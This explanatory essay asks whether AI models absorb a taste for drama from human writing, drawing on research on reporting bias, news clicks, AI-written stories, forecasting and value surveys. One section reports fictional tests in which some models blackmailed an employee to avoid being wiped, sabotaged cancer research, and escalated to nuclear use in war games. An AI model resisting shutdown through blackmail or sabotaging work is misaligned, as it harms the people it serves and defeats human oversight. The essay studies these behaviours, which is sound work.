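# Whether an AI's learned taste for drama distorts human values or reflects a real value for challenge

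## How an AI could learn a taste for drama from human writing

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn most of what they know about human life from text that people wrote. People write about wars, crimes, feuds and disasters far more often than about ordinary days. An AI that learned what people value from this text might therefore favour futures full of trouble over calm ones if it later had charge of human lives. This preference could be a distortion caused by what people bother to write down, or it could reflect a real human value, since people seek out difficulty and often admire those who overcome it.

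Here, drama means conflict, crisis and reversal of the kind that makes an event worth reporting or narrating, such as passengers experience in a shipwreck. Challenge means working hard toward a goal one has accepted, with a real chance of failing, as in learning the violin.

Suppose an AI could arrange the next hundred years for the same million people in one of two ways. In the eventful future, rival cities go to war twice, an epidemic kills thousands, a government falls, and families lose fortunes and win them back. Many people die young, and some show great courage. In the contented future, nearly everyone is safe and healthy. People raise children, argue with their neighbours, practise trades and grow old, and newspapers have little to report. If the AI judged which future was truer to human values by what people have written about most, it would find the eventful one more recognisably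 human, but if it judged by how most people spend most of their days, it would pick the contented one.

A preserver is an AI that has power over human circumstances and keeps humanity alive according to its learned picture of human life. No existing system has that power. A preserver could harm people without being hostile, because keeping them alive doesn't determine what sort of lives they have, and the preserver would decide that from that learned picture.

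### How a language model learns from text

The picture begins to form in pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word across a vast body of text. Roland and So (2026), in *Generative AI & Fictionality*, trace the idea to the mathematician Claude Shannon, who in 1948 estimated such probabilities by counting. To predict what follows "Call me", one looks through a collection of writing and tallies how often "Ishmael" comes next. A modern model replaces the tallies with a neural network, which can handle sequences that it has never met. For a text of N words, training lowers the quantity

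−(1/N) Σ log p(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the model gave to each word that actually came next. The quantity is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often words follow one another in the training text. Pretraining therefore pulls a model towards the way people write. Nothing in the formula refers to how often the events in the text happen.

After pretraining, a model continues whatever text it receives, and may answer a question with more questions. In post-training, developers train it further on example conversations and reward the answers that human or AI graders prefer, until it behaves as an assistant. This stage can suppress habits the model picked up in pretraining and can add new ones.

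### How much drama the text contains

Gordon and Van Durme, in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), used the term "reporting bias" for the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. They took their counts from about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" occurs 2.8 million times in it, "breathed" 725,000 times and "hugged" 610,000 times. "Was late" is some 15 times as common as "was on time". Travel accidents allow a closer comparison, because official statistics exist for them:

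| Vehicle | Crashes in the United States, 2006 | Mentions of such crashes in the web text |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 |
| Aeroplane | 83 | 603,933 |

That comes to about 0.4 mentions per car crash, 2.7 per motorcycle crash and 7,300 per aeroplane crash. The ratios are rough because web pages also describe crashes from other years and countries, but the gap is so wide that more exact figures would not close it.

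Gordon and Van Durme give two reasons for the bias. Speakers leave out what their listeners can already assume, such as that a man has two legs, and they choose topics that people find interesting. People therefore over-report whatever is noteworthy, and drama is only one part of that. In the same web text, "laughed" is more common than "murdered", and "won the race" occurs more than six times as often as "lost the race", although most races have more losers than winners.

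Publishers have a commercial reason to push further in this direction. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed headline tests from Upworthy, a website that showed randomly chosen visitors different headlines for the same story and counted the clicks. Because the story stayed the same, the comparison isolated the effect of the wording. The analysis covered 12,448 tests run between January 2013 and April 2015, with 53,699 headlines shown 205 million times in total. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These changes are relative, so one more negative word would raise the average click rate of 1.39% to about 1.42%.

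J. Nathan Matias (2024), one of the researchers who published the archive, reported that a technical fault might have spoiled the random assignment in 22% of the tests, but Robertson's team got nearly identical results after excluding those tests. An effect of this size matters little for one headline, but editors can act on it every day. The title of another study, *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media*, indicates that sharing adds to the incentive to use negative words. However, negative wording is only a rough measure of drama. Words of sadness raised clicks at Upworthy, and words of anger had no clear effect. Words of fear lowered clicks, which suggests that readers don't simply want danger.

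Fiction is the other obvious source of drama, since most novels need some conflict to keep going. Roland and So cite a count by the journalist Alex Reisner, who found that about a third of the roughly 170,000 books in the training set of Meta's LLaMA model were fiction. OpenAI's first GPT, built in 2018, was trained on about 7,000 novels. But books are only one part of newer training sets, and the web contains a very different mix of writing. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted a cleaned web collection of 200 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) by format and by topic. Creative writing, including poems and song lyrics, made up 1.9% of the collection, compared with 9.0% for news articles, 11.5% for product pages and 22.9% for personal blogs. Pages about crime and law made up 3.1%, less than the 3.6% about food and dining.

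These shares depend on which filter the developer uses, so no single figure describes how much fiction training data contains. Wettig and colleagues examined one filter that favours text resembling a reference set made up mostly of chatbot conversations. It raised creative writing to 5.4% and cut news articles to 3.9%. Another filter, which favours educational pages, lowered creative writing to 1.3%.

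Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*, trained a classifier to score conflict in three-sentence passages from Dolma, an open collection of 3 trillion tokens. The scale runs from 1 (conflict is not central) to 5 (extremely central), and conflict includes inner struggle and struggle against institutions or nature as well as quarrels between people. Across some 13 million passages, the scores cluster near 1, even though the sample was chosen to contain more narrative than Dolma as a whole. Scores are higher in Reddit posts, Project Gutenberg books, and pages about crime and law. The scores probably understate the conflict in novels, because three sentences can miss a tension that builds over a chapter, but conflict is still not central to most of this text.

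Everyday vocabulary also leans positive. Dodds, Clark and colleagues (2014), in *Human language reveals a universal positivity bias*, took the most frequent words from 24 bodies of text in ten languages, including books, news, social media, film subtitles and song lyrics. They paid native speakers to rate each word from 1 (saddest) to 9 (happiest), with 5 as neutral, and collected about five million ratings. In all 24, the median word scored above 5, and rare words were nearly as positive as common ones.

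This is consistent with the counts of murders and plane crashes, because the raters judged words in isolation, and a report of a kidnapping is full of words like "mother", "home" and "friend". Dodds and colleagues say their result does not mean that every text leans positive, and they show long stretches of *Moby Dick* and *Crime and Punishment* that do not. An earlier study of English, *Positivity of the English language* (2011), adds that a mostly positive vocabulary is compatible with negative emotions being more potent. *Linguistic effects on news headline success*, a second analysis of the Upworthy archive, cites evidence that bad events leave stronger memories than good ones. In the headlines that Robertson and colleagues studied, positive words were slightly more common than negative ones (2.83% of all words against 2.62%), but negative words drew more clicks. Dodds and colleagues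 do rule out the idea that a model learns only from accounts of misery.

### The worry in four premises

The worry about a preserver needs all of the following to be true:

1. Human text overrepresents drama, compared with the lives people lead.
2. A model trained on that text absorbs the weighting.
3. The weighting becomes a preference about the world, and does not stay a habit of writing.
4. A powerful AI acts on that preference.

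The claim that text overrepresents drama is well supported for particular events, such as murders and plane crashes. It is much weaker for a whole training set, which also contains recipes, reviews and product pages that dilute the crime reports. Developers could reduce the share of crime reports further by choosing different sources or filters.

Absorption can fail because a model may learn how common things are even when the frequency of mentions is misleading. Ordinary life leaves traces in text even when nobody describes it. Gordon and Van Durme point out that a careful reader can infer from "I hadn't slept in days" that people normally sleep every day. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (2022) tested a simple case, the typical colours of objects, which people seldom state. Small models had amplified the bias in the text, while very large ones came closer to human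 judgements. Colours are very different from the proportion of peace to war in a human life, though, and *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) concludes from earlier research that models overcome reporting bias only in part. Johnson and colleagues did not test whether the conflict in pretraining text changes what a model does.

After post-training, a model's taste in stories may have little to do with the average of what people wrote. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) reports that post-training narrows the range of themes and emotions in AI fiction. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) found the name "Elias" 900 times as often in AI-written stories as in published novels, a quirk that may come from post-training data.

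The step from writing to preference seems the least certain. A crime novelist can write many books about murder without wanting anyone to be killed. Similarly, a model could predict a murder in the next chapter of a thriller but never choose an action that made a real murder more likely. Its predictions depend on context, so it learns what tends to come next in a thriller separately from what tends to come next in a gardening column. The worry holds only if something in training turns these expectations into a standard the model uses to compare real outcomes. Experiments are needed to find out whether current models show any sign of such a standard.

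An AI could also produce the same result without a taste for drama. If people told it to preserve human life as it has always been, it would have to form a belief about what human life has been like. If it based that belief on newspapers and novels without correcting for reporting bias, it might maintain a rate of violence and upheaval that no typical community ever had, and consider this faithful. The error would be in its beliefs rather than its values, so better statistics could correct it. A preference for eventful lives would remain even if the AI knew exactly how people live.

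Finally, an AI with a preference for drama might not act on it. It could give more weight to preventing suffering, or to what the people in its care tell it they want. Laws, other AI systems or human overseers could stop it, and AI might never hold a preserver's power at all. The argument also requires all four premises to be true. As an illustration, if each had an 80% chance of being true given those before it, the chance that all four hold would be about 41%. Even a much smaller chance could deserve attention when the outcome affects everyone alive.

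### The rival reading

Another view is that people write about struggle because they value it. The prominence of drama in text would then be evidence of human values rather than an error to correct. On this view, courage, loyalty and achievement become visible under pressure, so a record of human life without pressure would omit much of what people admire. An AI that learned to prize struggle from human writing would have learned something true. A similar idea appears in debates about utopia, including what the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls fun theory, the study of what would make a very good future worth living in.

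Gordon and Van Durme give this reading some support. One of their hypotheses is that people write more about the things they value, even when they have nothing surprising to report. If so, how often a topic appears in text is some evidence of what people value, even though it distorts the facts. Their own example shows that this evidence is hard to interpret. In reports of a Californian forest fire, people mention the homes that burned and the neighbours who died, and say little about the chipmunks, because they value homes and neighbours. They mention the fire only because it threatened them, so the coverage doesn't suggest that Californians want more fires.

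The races are different because people do value winning, which they write about far more than losing. Winning also requires effort and a real chance of defeat, so the struggle is part of what people prize. A preserver cannot tell from word counts alone how much of the writing about struggle is like the fire and how much is like the race.

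## Whether current AI models favour drama

Researchers can test on existing models whether a model absorbs the drama in its training text and whether what it absorbs becomes a preference about the world. The worry depends on both premises. A taste for drama could appear in the stories a model writes, the events it predicts, the way it acts in a scenario, or the values it reports. These may not agree, since a model might write quiet stories but predict wars, or report that it values security but escalate a simulated conflict. Actions come closest to what a preserver would do, so they should count most, although the tests of action described below all use invented scenarios.

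### The stories models write

Rettberg and Wigers (2025), in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, found that stories by gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, contain little conflict, so the model does not simply reproduce published fiction's emphasis on it. They asked for 50 stories of 1,500 words from each of 236 countries, 11,800 in total. In the typical American story, a woman comes home to her small town after stressful years in the city. A friend or neighbour tells her that people are leaving, or that a developer wants to demolish the old buildings. She organises a community event, the town recovers, and she decides to stay. The plot hardly changes between countries, though Norwegian stories add forest spirits, and in one Ghanaian story the main character revives a village by teaching everyone traditional dances. Romance is almost absent, and real-world conflicts appear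 only in softened form.

The prompt may explain part of this, since a request for a "Norwegian story" invites folklore and heritage. One small model is also a narrow sample. Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison in *StoryScope*. They used a language model to turn each of 10,272 human-written short stories into a writing prompt, then gave the prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. With the human originals, this produced 61,608 stories, averaging about 4,750 words. Gemini 3 Flash then answered 304 questions about each story, such as whether it had any subplots. Its answers agreed well with those of two human readers on a sample of 12 stories.

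| Feature of the story | Human authors | Five models, average |
|---|---|---|
| No subplots | 57% | 79% |
| Main events end in understanding or acceptance | 27% | 47% |
| The main character's choices settle the outcome | 46% | 69% |
| The main character's choices are morally ambiguous | 59% | 38% |
| How far a surprise changes the meaning of earlier scenes (1 to 5) | 3.28 | 2.95 |

The models wrote tidier stories than the human authors, with fewer side conflicts and weaker reversals, but their level of drama varied. Claude's stories were the calmest. Their events escalated less than those in stories by the human authors or any other model, and they tended to end quietly. Gemini set 88% of its stories in bleak and oppressive places, although it also wrote the tidiest endings. GPT-5.4 used gossip and rumour to drive the plot in 64% of its stories, against 44% to 55% for the other sources.

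Russell and colleagues tested how models develop trouble that someone has given them, since each prompt included the situation and conflict of a published story. One asks for a story about a bone specialist who helps the police with two cases of burned human remains. Rettberg and Wigers used an open prompt and found that one model added little trouble by itself. Both results suggest that models tend towards calm, as did an earlier study by Tian and colleagues (2024), which found that stories by language models were uniformly positive and lacked tension.

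All of the models in these two studies had been through post-training, so the results don't show how they wrote before it. *Narrative Flattening* reported that post-training narrows the themes and emotions in AI fiction, which suggests that this stage is at least partly responsible. Whatever the cause, the finished assistants don't write drama in the same proportion as it appears in their training text. This counts against the simplest version of the absorption premise, but it is weaker evidence about what the models would prefer for real people.

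### The events models predict

A preserver would also need to know how often things happen, and it might try to learn this from the news. *The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) gives an example of how that can go wrong. Lu and Zhang used 500 yes-or-no questions from prediction platforms, where people forecast future events. All had since been settled, only 15% of them as "yes". For each question, a language model searched 17.4 million news articles, kept the relevant ones, summarised them and estimated a probability.

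Lu and Zhang mainly tested whether planted false articles could mislead such a system, but their runs on genuine news are more useful here. The average forecast was 0.20 when the model had no articles to read and 0.46 when it had three to five. Part of that difference could be justified, because events that attract coverage may also be more likely to happen. However, when one model answered the same 500 questions with and without the news search, its average forecast still rose from 0.33 without the search to 0.49 with it, and its mean squared error rose from 0.159 to 0.250.

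This looks like reporting bias that takes effect while a model reads rather than during its training. A model that treats every article as strong evidence will predict that too many events will happen. The error affects predictions of welcome events as well as disasters. One question, for example, asked whether the football club Nice would win the French league. An instruction that stressed base rates (how often events of that kind occur) roughly halved the bias. Lu and Zhang used small models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), so the error may differ in size in the strongest systems.

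Other forecasting errors differ in direction from model to model. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, tested 16 models from eight companies on 60 scenarios about matters such as exams, business projects and health. They asked each model for the probability of success and, separately, for the probability of failure. They then calculated

skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure)),

with both probabilities in per cent, and classed a positive skew as optimism. Fourteen models had positive scores, from +4.2 for Gemini Pro 3.1 to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash. Claude Opus 4.6 scored −5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored −7.7. When a scenario stated the true probability, every model repeated it and the skew disappeared.

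"Optimism" is a questionable name for this score, which equals P(success) + P(failure) − 100. A model that gave 60% to success and 60% to failure would score +20 without favouring either. A model that always gave 90% to success and 10% to failure would score zero, however unlikely success really was. A positive skew may mean that a model overrates whichever outcome it is asked about, which would resemble the effect of news coverage. On either interpretation, the score is weak evidence about drama, since passing an exam is about as eventful as failing it.

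The study compares 11 models before and after post-training. Post-training lowered the skew by 5.6 to 16.2 points in all five models from Alibaba's Qwen family and raised it by 15.2 to 40.9 points in all four from Meta's Llama family. Before post-training, the scores ranged from −33.7 to +16.1. Some of these figures are uncertain because three of the pretrained models often failed to give a usable answer. Even so, learning from human text did not give these models a common skew, and post-training could move a model's skew in either direction. If the same is true of drama, the habits of human writers would not determine how much a finished model favours it.

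### How models act in a dramatic scenario

The best evidence that stories can shape what a model does comes from Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. In 2025 it reported that models from several companies sometimes took harmful actions in fictional tests. In one test, an AI that handled a company's email learned that an employee was about to wipe it and that he was having an affair. The AI could accept the shutdown or object to it openly, but some models blackmailed the employee by threatening to expose the affair.

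*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces this behaviour to a gap in post-training. The Claude 4 models had learned how to behave mostly from chat conversations, and very little of that training showed an AI using tools to carry out a task. The researchers hypothesise that the model therefore treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and did what its pretraining text had led it to expect of an AI in such a story. They think it most likely learned these expectations from the many science-fiction stories in which AIs behave badly.

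One test gave some support to this idea. Given a chance to sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the prompt gave the AI a randomly chosen name than when it called the AI Claude. Post-training had taught the model how Claude behaves, and a different name seems to have weakened the effect of that training. The model still misbehaved quite often under the name Claude, so the name accounts for only part of the problem.

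The researchers also tried to change the expectations. They trained a model on invented stories in which AIs behave well, along with documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of the character and values it wants Claude to have. The stories weren't about blackmail or situations like those in the tests. With a large, well-made set of this material, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Training on conversations in which Claude advises a user about an ethical dilemma worked well too. Three million tokens of these conversations did as much as about 85 million tokens of examples that closely resembled the tests. Since the user faced the dilemma, not the AI, the model must have learned something more general than how to pass the test.

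Post-training may instead have accidentally rewarded the bad behaviour. The researchers consider this unlikely, because behaviour improved during reinforcement learning (training by reward) even in a model that had not been trained on the new documents. However, their experiments do not isolate the effect of drama. They changed the AI's name and its training text, but a direct test would present the same dilemma once as a thriller and once as a dull office memo. The researchers are also unsure what made the stories work, and say that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have been enough.

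Later models do much better. Claude Opus 4.5 never blackmailed anyone in Anthropic's tests of this kind. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never did, but Anthropic had trained it on similar scenarios, and it misbehaved more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike them. Kutasov and colleagues warn that a score of 0% on these tests does not guarantee good behaviour elsewhere.

A model can act out a dramatic plot without preferring dramatic outcomes if it mistakes its situation for a story and plays the expected part. This could cause harm without the preference that the third premise requires. A preserver would be especially prone to this mistake, because an AI with power over humanity is a stock situation in science fiction. Its developers could not fully test it in that situation beforehand, so they would depend on its good behaviour carrying over from ordinary cases.

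In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers already in conflict, over 21 games and 329 turns in total. On each turn, both sides chose simultaneously from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. At least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack, the kind that could destroy a country, in 76%. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, even when it was losing.

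Full nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because random accidents built into the simulation turned two less extreme moves into all-out attacks.

The models may have escalated because the war games invited it. In his instructions, Payne described one of the leaders as unpredictable, and in some scenarios he told a player that its opportunity might not come again. The games also had winners, and restrained players tended to lose. GPT-5.2 was the most cautious player in games without a deadline, and it lost all of those it played against the other models. A capable player could escalate simply because escalation worked. Payne calls the scenarios "deliberately artificial" and acknowledges that he couldn't fully separate the effect of deadlines from the rest of each scenario.

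The objection explains a good deal, but models in the same scenario behaved very differently. In a crisis over an alliance, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without using a nuclear weapon, while Claude and Gemini threatened strategic attacks within 16 turns. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne suspects that post-training made it reluctant to escalate, and that the prospect of certain defeat overcame this reluctance.

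Payne suggests that the models' readiness to use tactical nuclear weapons might come from their training text, which includes a large Cold War literature that treats such weapons as usable. If so, it would be a clear case of a model absorbing a distorted record, since no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But he did not test this explanation, and he also considers others, such as that models lack the fear that restrains human leaders. He cites an earlier comparison by Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in which models acted more aggressively than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. In that comparison, the framing of a scenario also strongly affected the models.

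The results for Claude show that a model's stories reveal little about how it acts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the least escalating stories in Russell and colleagues' comparison, but Claude Sonnet 4, an earlier version, threatened strategic nuclear attack in 64% of its games, more often than either rival. Changes between the two versions could explain some of the difference. Kutasov and colleagues also found Sonnet 4's post-training inadequate for acting with tools, so its play may not represent later versions.

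### The values models report

Psychologists often measure values with Shalom Schwartz's scheme of ten basic values, which include security, power and benevolence. Another is stimulation, the value placed on excitement, novelty and challenge in life. A model that favoured eventful lives would probably score high on stimulation, but a high score would not by itself prove a taste for drama, because someone who loves learning difficult music could also score high.

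*Value Portrait* (Han, Choi et al., 2025) measured all ten Schwartz values in 44 models. Standard questionnaires suit this poorly because they were probably in the models' training data, and because items such as "I am talkative" make little sense for a machine. The study instead used 104 real questions that people had put to chatbots, internet forums and an advice column, with five generated answers to each. The 681 participants filled in a Schwartz questionnaire and rated how similar answers were to their own thoughts, with about 46 people rating each answer. An answer became a measure of stimulation if people who scored high on stimulation tended to identify with it. Each model then rated the answers in the same way, and its scores were adjusted for its own average rating.

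Most models scored high on benevolence, self-direction and security, which covers safety and stability, and low on power, achievement and tradition. Stimulation scored close to neutral, so the models showed no special preference for excitement. Like the models, people usually rank benevolence above stimulation.

The scores depend on the character a model is playing. When Han and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer as a left-wing person, it scored 0.39 points higher on stimulation than when it answered as a right-wing person. Left-wing and right-wing people in a large European survey differed by only 0.07 points. Like the effect of the AI's name in Anthropic's tests, this makes it hard to distinguish the model's own values from those of the character it is playing.

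Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, found a similar pattern using a different method. They asked people and models for the morals of 14 novels from different countries, using plot summaries translated into 14 languages, and compared 588 human morals with 392 from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models' morals expressed security and benevolence more often than the human ones, and power, achievement and hedonism less often. A model can evidently draw a moral about kindness or safety from a story about conflict, whereas the worry about preservers assumes that it will mistake what stories describe for what people want.

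The comparison has weaknesses. Wu and Piper used GPT-4o and Gemini, which had also written morals for the study, to decide which values each moral expressed. GPT-4o found none of Schwartz's values in 35.9% of the human morals, against 2.6% of the models' morals, but this may be only because the models state familiar values more plainly. Wu and Piper also replaced about 12% of the human morals because they looked like AI writing, though they report that restoring them did not change their main similarity comparisons.

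The values a model reports are weak evidence of how it will act. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), which gives models a 40-item Schwartz questionnaire, has the subtitle "Convergent Morality and Divergent Action in LLMs". The blackmail tests are a concrete reason for caution. After training on documents about the constitution, Kutasov and colleagues' models still gave different answers about what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, and the gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5.

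### From these behaviours to whole futures

Together, the studies give the second premise limited support. Pretraining seems to leave a model with expectations about how dramatic situations unfold, and these can affect its actions in settings that post-training has not prepared it for. But they don't show up as a general liking for drama. The finished models mostly write calm stories, and their self-reports show no special attachment to excitement. They overestimate how many events will happen, but this looks like a mistaken belief about the world.

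Post-training appears to influence a model's behaviour more than the subject matter of the pretraining text does, but its effects are uneven. A model may be gentle in conversation and still behave badly when it is given tools, a deadline or an unfamiliar name. Developers can extend the training to cover such cases, as Anthropic did, but they can't anticipate every situation, so the remaining effects of pretraining matter in practice even if they don't appear in ordinary conversations.

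None of these studies directly tests the third premise, which concerns preferences about real outcomes. Payne's models played to win a game, and the model in Anthropic's blackmail test had a goal and faced a threat to its existence. No model in either study chose between an eventful and a contented life for other people. A suitable experiment would have a model choose between two futures for the same population, with equal wealth, health and length of life, that differ only in the amount of conflict and upheaval. Otherwise, a model might reject the eventful future simply because more people die in it.

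The experimenters would need to present the choice in several forms. They could swap the order of the two futures, change the AI's name, and describe the same events in the style of a novel and in the style of a statistical report. If a model's choice changed with the style, the model would probably be following genre conventions. The experimenters should also test models from before and after post-training, and sometimes ask a model to divide resources between the two futures instead of only saying which it prefers. If a model consistently chose the eventful future under all these conditions, that would be good evidence for the third premise.

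Such an experiment could also reveal the opposite bias. Rettberg and Wigers describe stories that put stability above change and tradition above growth, and Han and colleagues found that models rate security highly. Even without any taste for drama, a preserver with those leanings could misrepresent what people value and keep them safe in a world where nobody was free to leave the village, start a risky venture or overturn an old custom.

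## The difference between what holds attention and what people want

If a model did learn to prefer eventful futures from its training text, the preference would reflect human values only if people wanted such futures for themselves. There is a strong argument that the text doesn't show this, because people mostly write about what holds attention, which is different from what they want on reflection. Drivers slow down to look at a crash, but hardly any of them want more crashes. The amount of text about war, crime and disaster is therefore poor evidence of how much people want to live through them.

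The argument relies on two differences. People may click on a story without wanting more like it, and experiments on news and social media measure this difference. People may also want more such stories without wanting to live through the events, which research on sad and frightening art helps explain.

### How well bad news holds attention

In *News, Politics, and Negativity* (2015), Soroka and McAdams recorded viewers' bodily reactions to real news and found that reactions to negative stories were stronger and lasted longer. This fits the Upworthy headline tests, in which negative words drew more clicks.

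However, in an experiment reported in *Study teases out preference for positive news* (KU News, 2017), people chose actively positive stories as well as negative ones. A researcher named Muddiman took stories about a budget dispute in the Kansas legislature, removed the identifying details, and rewrote the headlines and opening paragraphs to make the politicians seem civil or uncivil. She then asked 480 people which article they would most like to read, with neutral political stories and a piece about Jane Austen as alternatives.

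The premise that writing tracks attention is therefore only roughly true. Bad events draw more attention, but so does good news that is striking enough. Training sets also include recipes and product pages, which weren't written to be gripping.

### The news people say they want and the news they choose

People often complain that the news is too negative. Trussler and Soroka (2013), in *Consumer Demand for Cynical and Negative News Frames*, tested whether the people who complain avoid negative stories when they think nobody is checking. They told 111 participants, mostly undergraduates at McGill University in Montreal, that the study would track their eye movements while they watched television news. Participants first had to spend a few minutes reading whatever they liked on a news page, supposedly to calibrate the equipment. There was no eye-tracker, and the researchers recorded which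 stories people opened.

Each participant saw 30 headlines in random order, drawn from 50 real stories about Canadian politics, and opened about three of the stories. Coders had scored each story's tone from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive). Each one-point increase lowered the odds that a participant would open a story by about 13%, so the odds were roughly a quarter lower for a clearly positive story than for a clearly negative one. The evidence for this effect is weak, since chance alone would produce an effect this large in up to a tenth of such studies.

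Afterwards, participants said whether they agreed that the media are too negative and cynical about politicians. Their answers did not predict their choices. Trussler and Soroka take this as a real gap between what people say they want and what they choose, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate link. The question was also about the media in general, and someone can think that newspapers are too cynical and still want to read a particular story about a corrupt minister.

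Other results count against a simple appetite for drama. The stories closest to drama in the sense used here treated politics as a contest, with winners, losers and dirty tricks. The odds that participants would open one were 37% lower than for a story about policy. Among the contest stories, a negative one had an estimated 8.6% chance of being opened and a positive one 4.8%. For policy stories, the chance was about 10% whatever the tone.

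Nationality also seemed to matter. Canadians had a 12.8% chance of opening a negative policy story and an 8.0% chance of opening a positive one. For the 37 foreign students, the figures were 10.7% and 11.2%. Trussler and Soroka suggest that people choose bad news partly because it seems more informative, and Canadians had more use for information about Canadian politics. If bad news were simply more entertaining, it should have attracted both groups. The difference between the groups is only weakly significant, so their explanation needs more evidence.

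If this is right, it strengthens the case for distortion. Voters who read about a scandal usually want to know whom to vote out. As with the reports of the Californian forest fire, their attention shows that the scandal matters to them, not that they want more scandals. An AI that treated attention as a sign of desire could mistake some things people want to avoid for things they value.

### What a feed selects and what its users want

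Social media companies have deliberately built systems that learn from attention. An engagement-based feed predicts which posts a user will reply to, share or linger over, and shows those first. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared such a feed with what its users said they wanted.

In February 2023, researchers recruited 806 American users of Twitter (now X). For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based feed would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The second set served as a baseline because it reflected the user's own decisions about whom to follow. Users then rated all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like each one.

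| Measure | Engagement feed compared with recent tweets, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweets | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards a political group | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader wants more tweets like these (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants more tweets like these (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

A standard deviation measures how widely the ratings usually vary, and researchers conventionally call a difference of 0.2 standard deviations small and one of 0.5 medium. The feed therefore increased anger considerably more than it increased satisfaction. Twitter's own experiments had shown that the feed made people spend more time on the platform, yet it also gave them political tweets they wanted less.

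For tweets as a whole, though, users slightly preferred what the engagement feed chose, so attention gave some indication, if a weak one, of what they wanted. The gap may differ in the wider population, because the participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general and rated only the top of each feed.

Milli and colleagues built a third feed for each user from the ten tweets that the user had most wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility and more happiness than the engagement feed. But almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common as in the engagement feed.

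Asking people what they want may not be enough to correct a taste for drama. A quick rating of a tweet is closer to endorsement than a click is, but it doesn't show what someone would want after careful thought. Some users may approve of an attack on their opponents in the moment but regret that politics has become so bitter. Others may still want the attacks after long thought, in which case their appetite for conflict is partly their own and not just imposed by the feed.

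### Why people enjoy sad and frightening art

Fiction differs from an irritating feed because people often endorse their taste for it. A reader can love a tragedy, return to it for decades and be glad to have read it, yet still not want its events to happen to her.

Psychologists developed the Distancing-Embracing model to explain how people can enjoy sadness, fear and even disgust in art. The distancing comes from what the audience knows. People watching a film about a shipwreck know that they are in a cinema, are safe and can leave. They see selected images of the wreck and feel none of the cold. If the film is fiction, they also know that nobody drowned. This knowledge makes enjoyment possible but doesn't explain why anyone would prefer a film about a shipwreck to one about a pleasant cruise.

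The embracing part is meant to explain that. Negative emotions grip attention, feel intense and stay in the memory, which is what artists want their work to do. The model lists five ways in which a work can turn them into enjoyment:

- Hope and fear alternate, which prevents boredom.
- Sadness mixes with pleasure, as when people feel moved.
- Beautiful language, music or images make painful material more pleasant to take in.
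- The audience finds a meaning in the suffering.
- The genre sets expectations, such as the happy ending of a fairy tale.

According to the model, enjoyment needs at least one element of distancing and at least one of these five.

Experiments support the claim about distance and suggest that it can make a bad feeling enjoyable without weakening it. When researchers showed people photographs of disgusting things, those who believed they were looking at art reported more positive feelings than those who believed the pictures were for teaching hygiene, though both groups felt equally disgusted.

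In another study, people recalled occasions when they had felt moved. The occasions from real life were much more often joyful than sad, while the reverse was true of those from fiction. An AI that learned only from what moves people in stories would misjudge what moves them in their own lives.

Distance may also help explain why fiction contains so much trouble. It makes painful things easier to enjoy, but it can make pleasant ones less appealing. In one experiment, people rated pleasant pictures as less positive when they believed the pictures were art. A shipwreck is far better to read about than to experience, while a good party loses much of its appeal on the page. Writers would then have a reason to choose the shipwreck even if all their readers wanted lives full of parties. Some of the drama in fiction would therefore be a product of the medium, although nobody has systematically compared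 works with more and less negative emotion to see how much that emotion adds.

People can be at a safe distance from real events as well as fictional ones. From a safe place, many people find footage of real volcanoes, tornadoes and plane crashes fascinating, even when it is live and they know the victims are real.

Writers often omit this condition, which is another case of reporting bias. A film reviewer may call a sinking thrilling without adding that she was glad to be watching it from a cinema seat. A model can still infer the condition, since people describe real shipwrecks very differently from films about them.

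### How much chosen attention reveals

Economists often infer what people value from their choices rather than their statements, an approach called revealed preference. It suggests a reply to the charge that an AI's taste for drama distorts human values. People pay for crime novels, stay up late to finish them and recommend them to friends, so they must value something in them. Dismissing this as a failure of self-control would be condescending.

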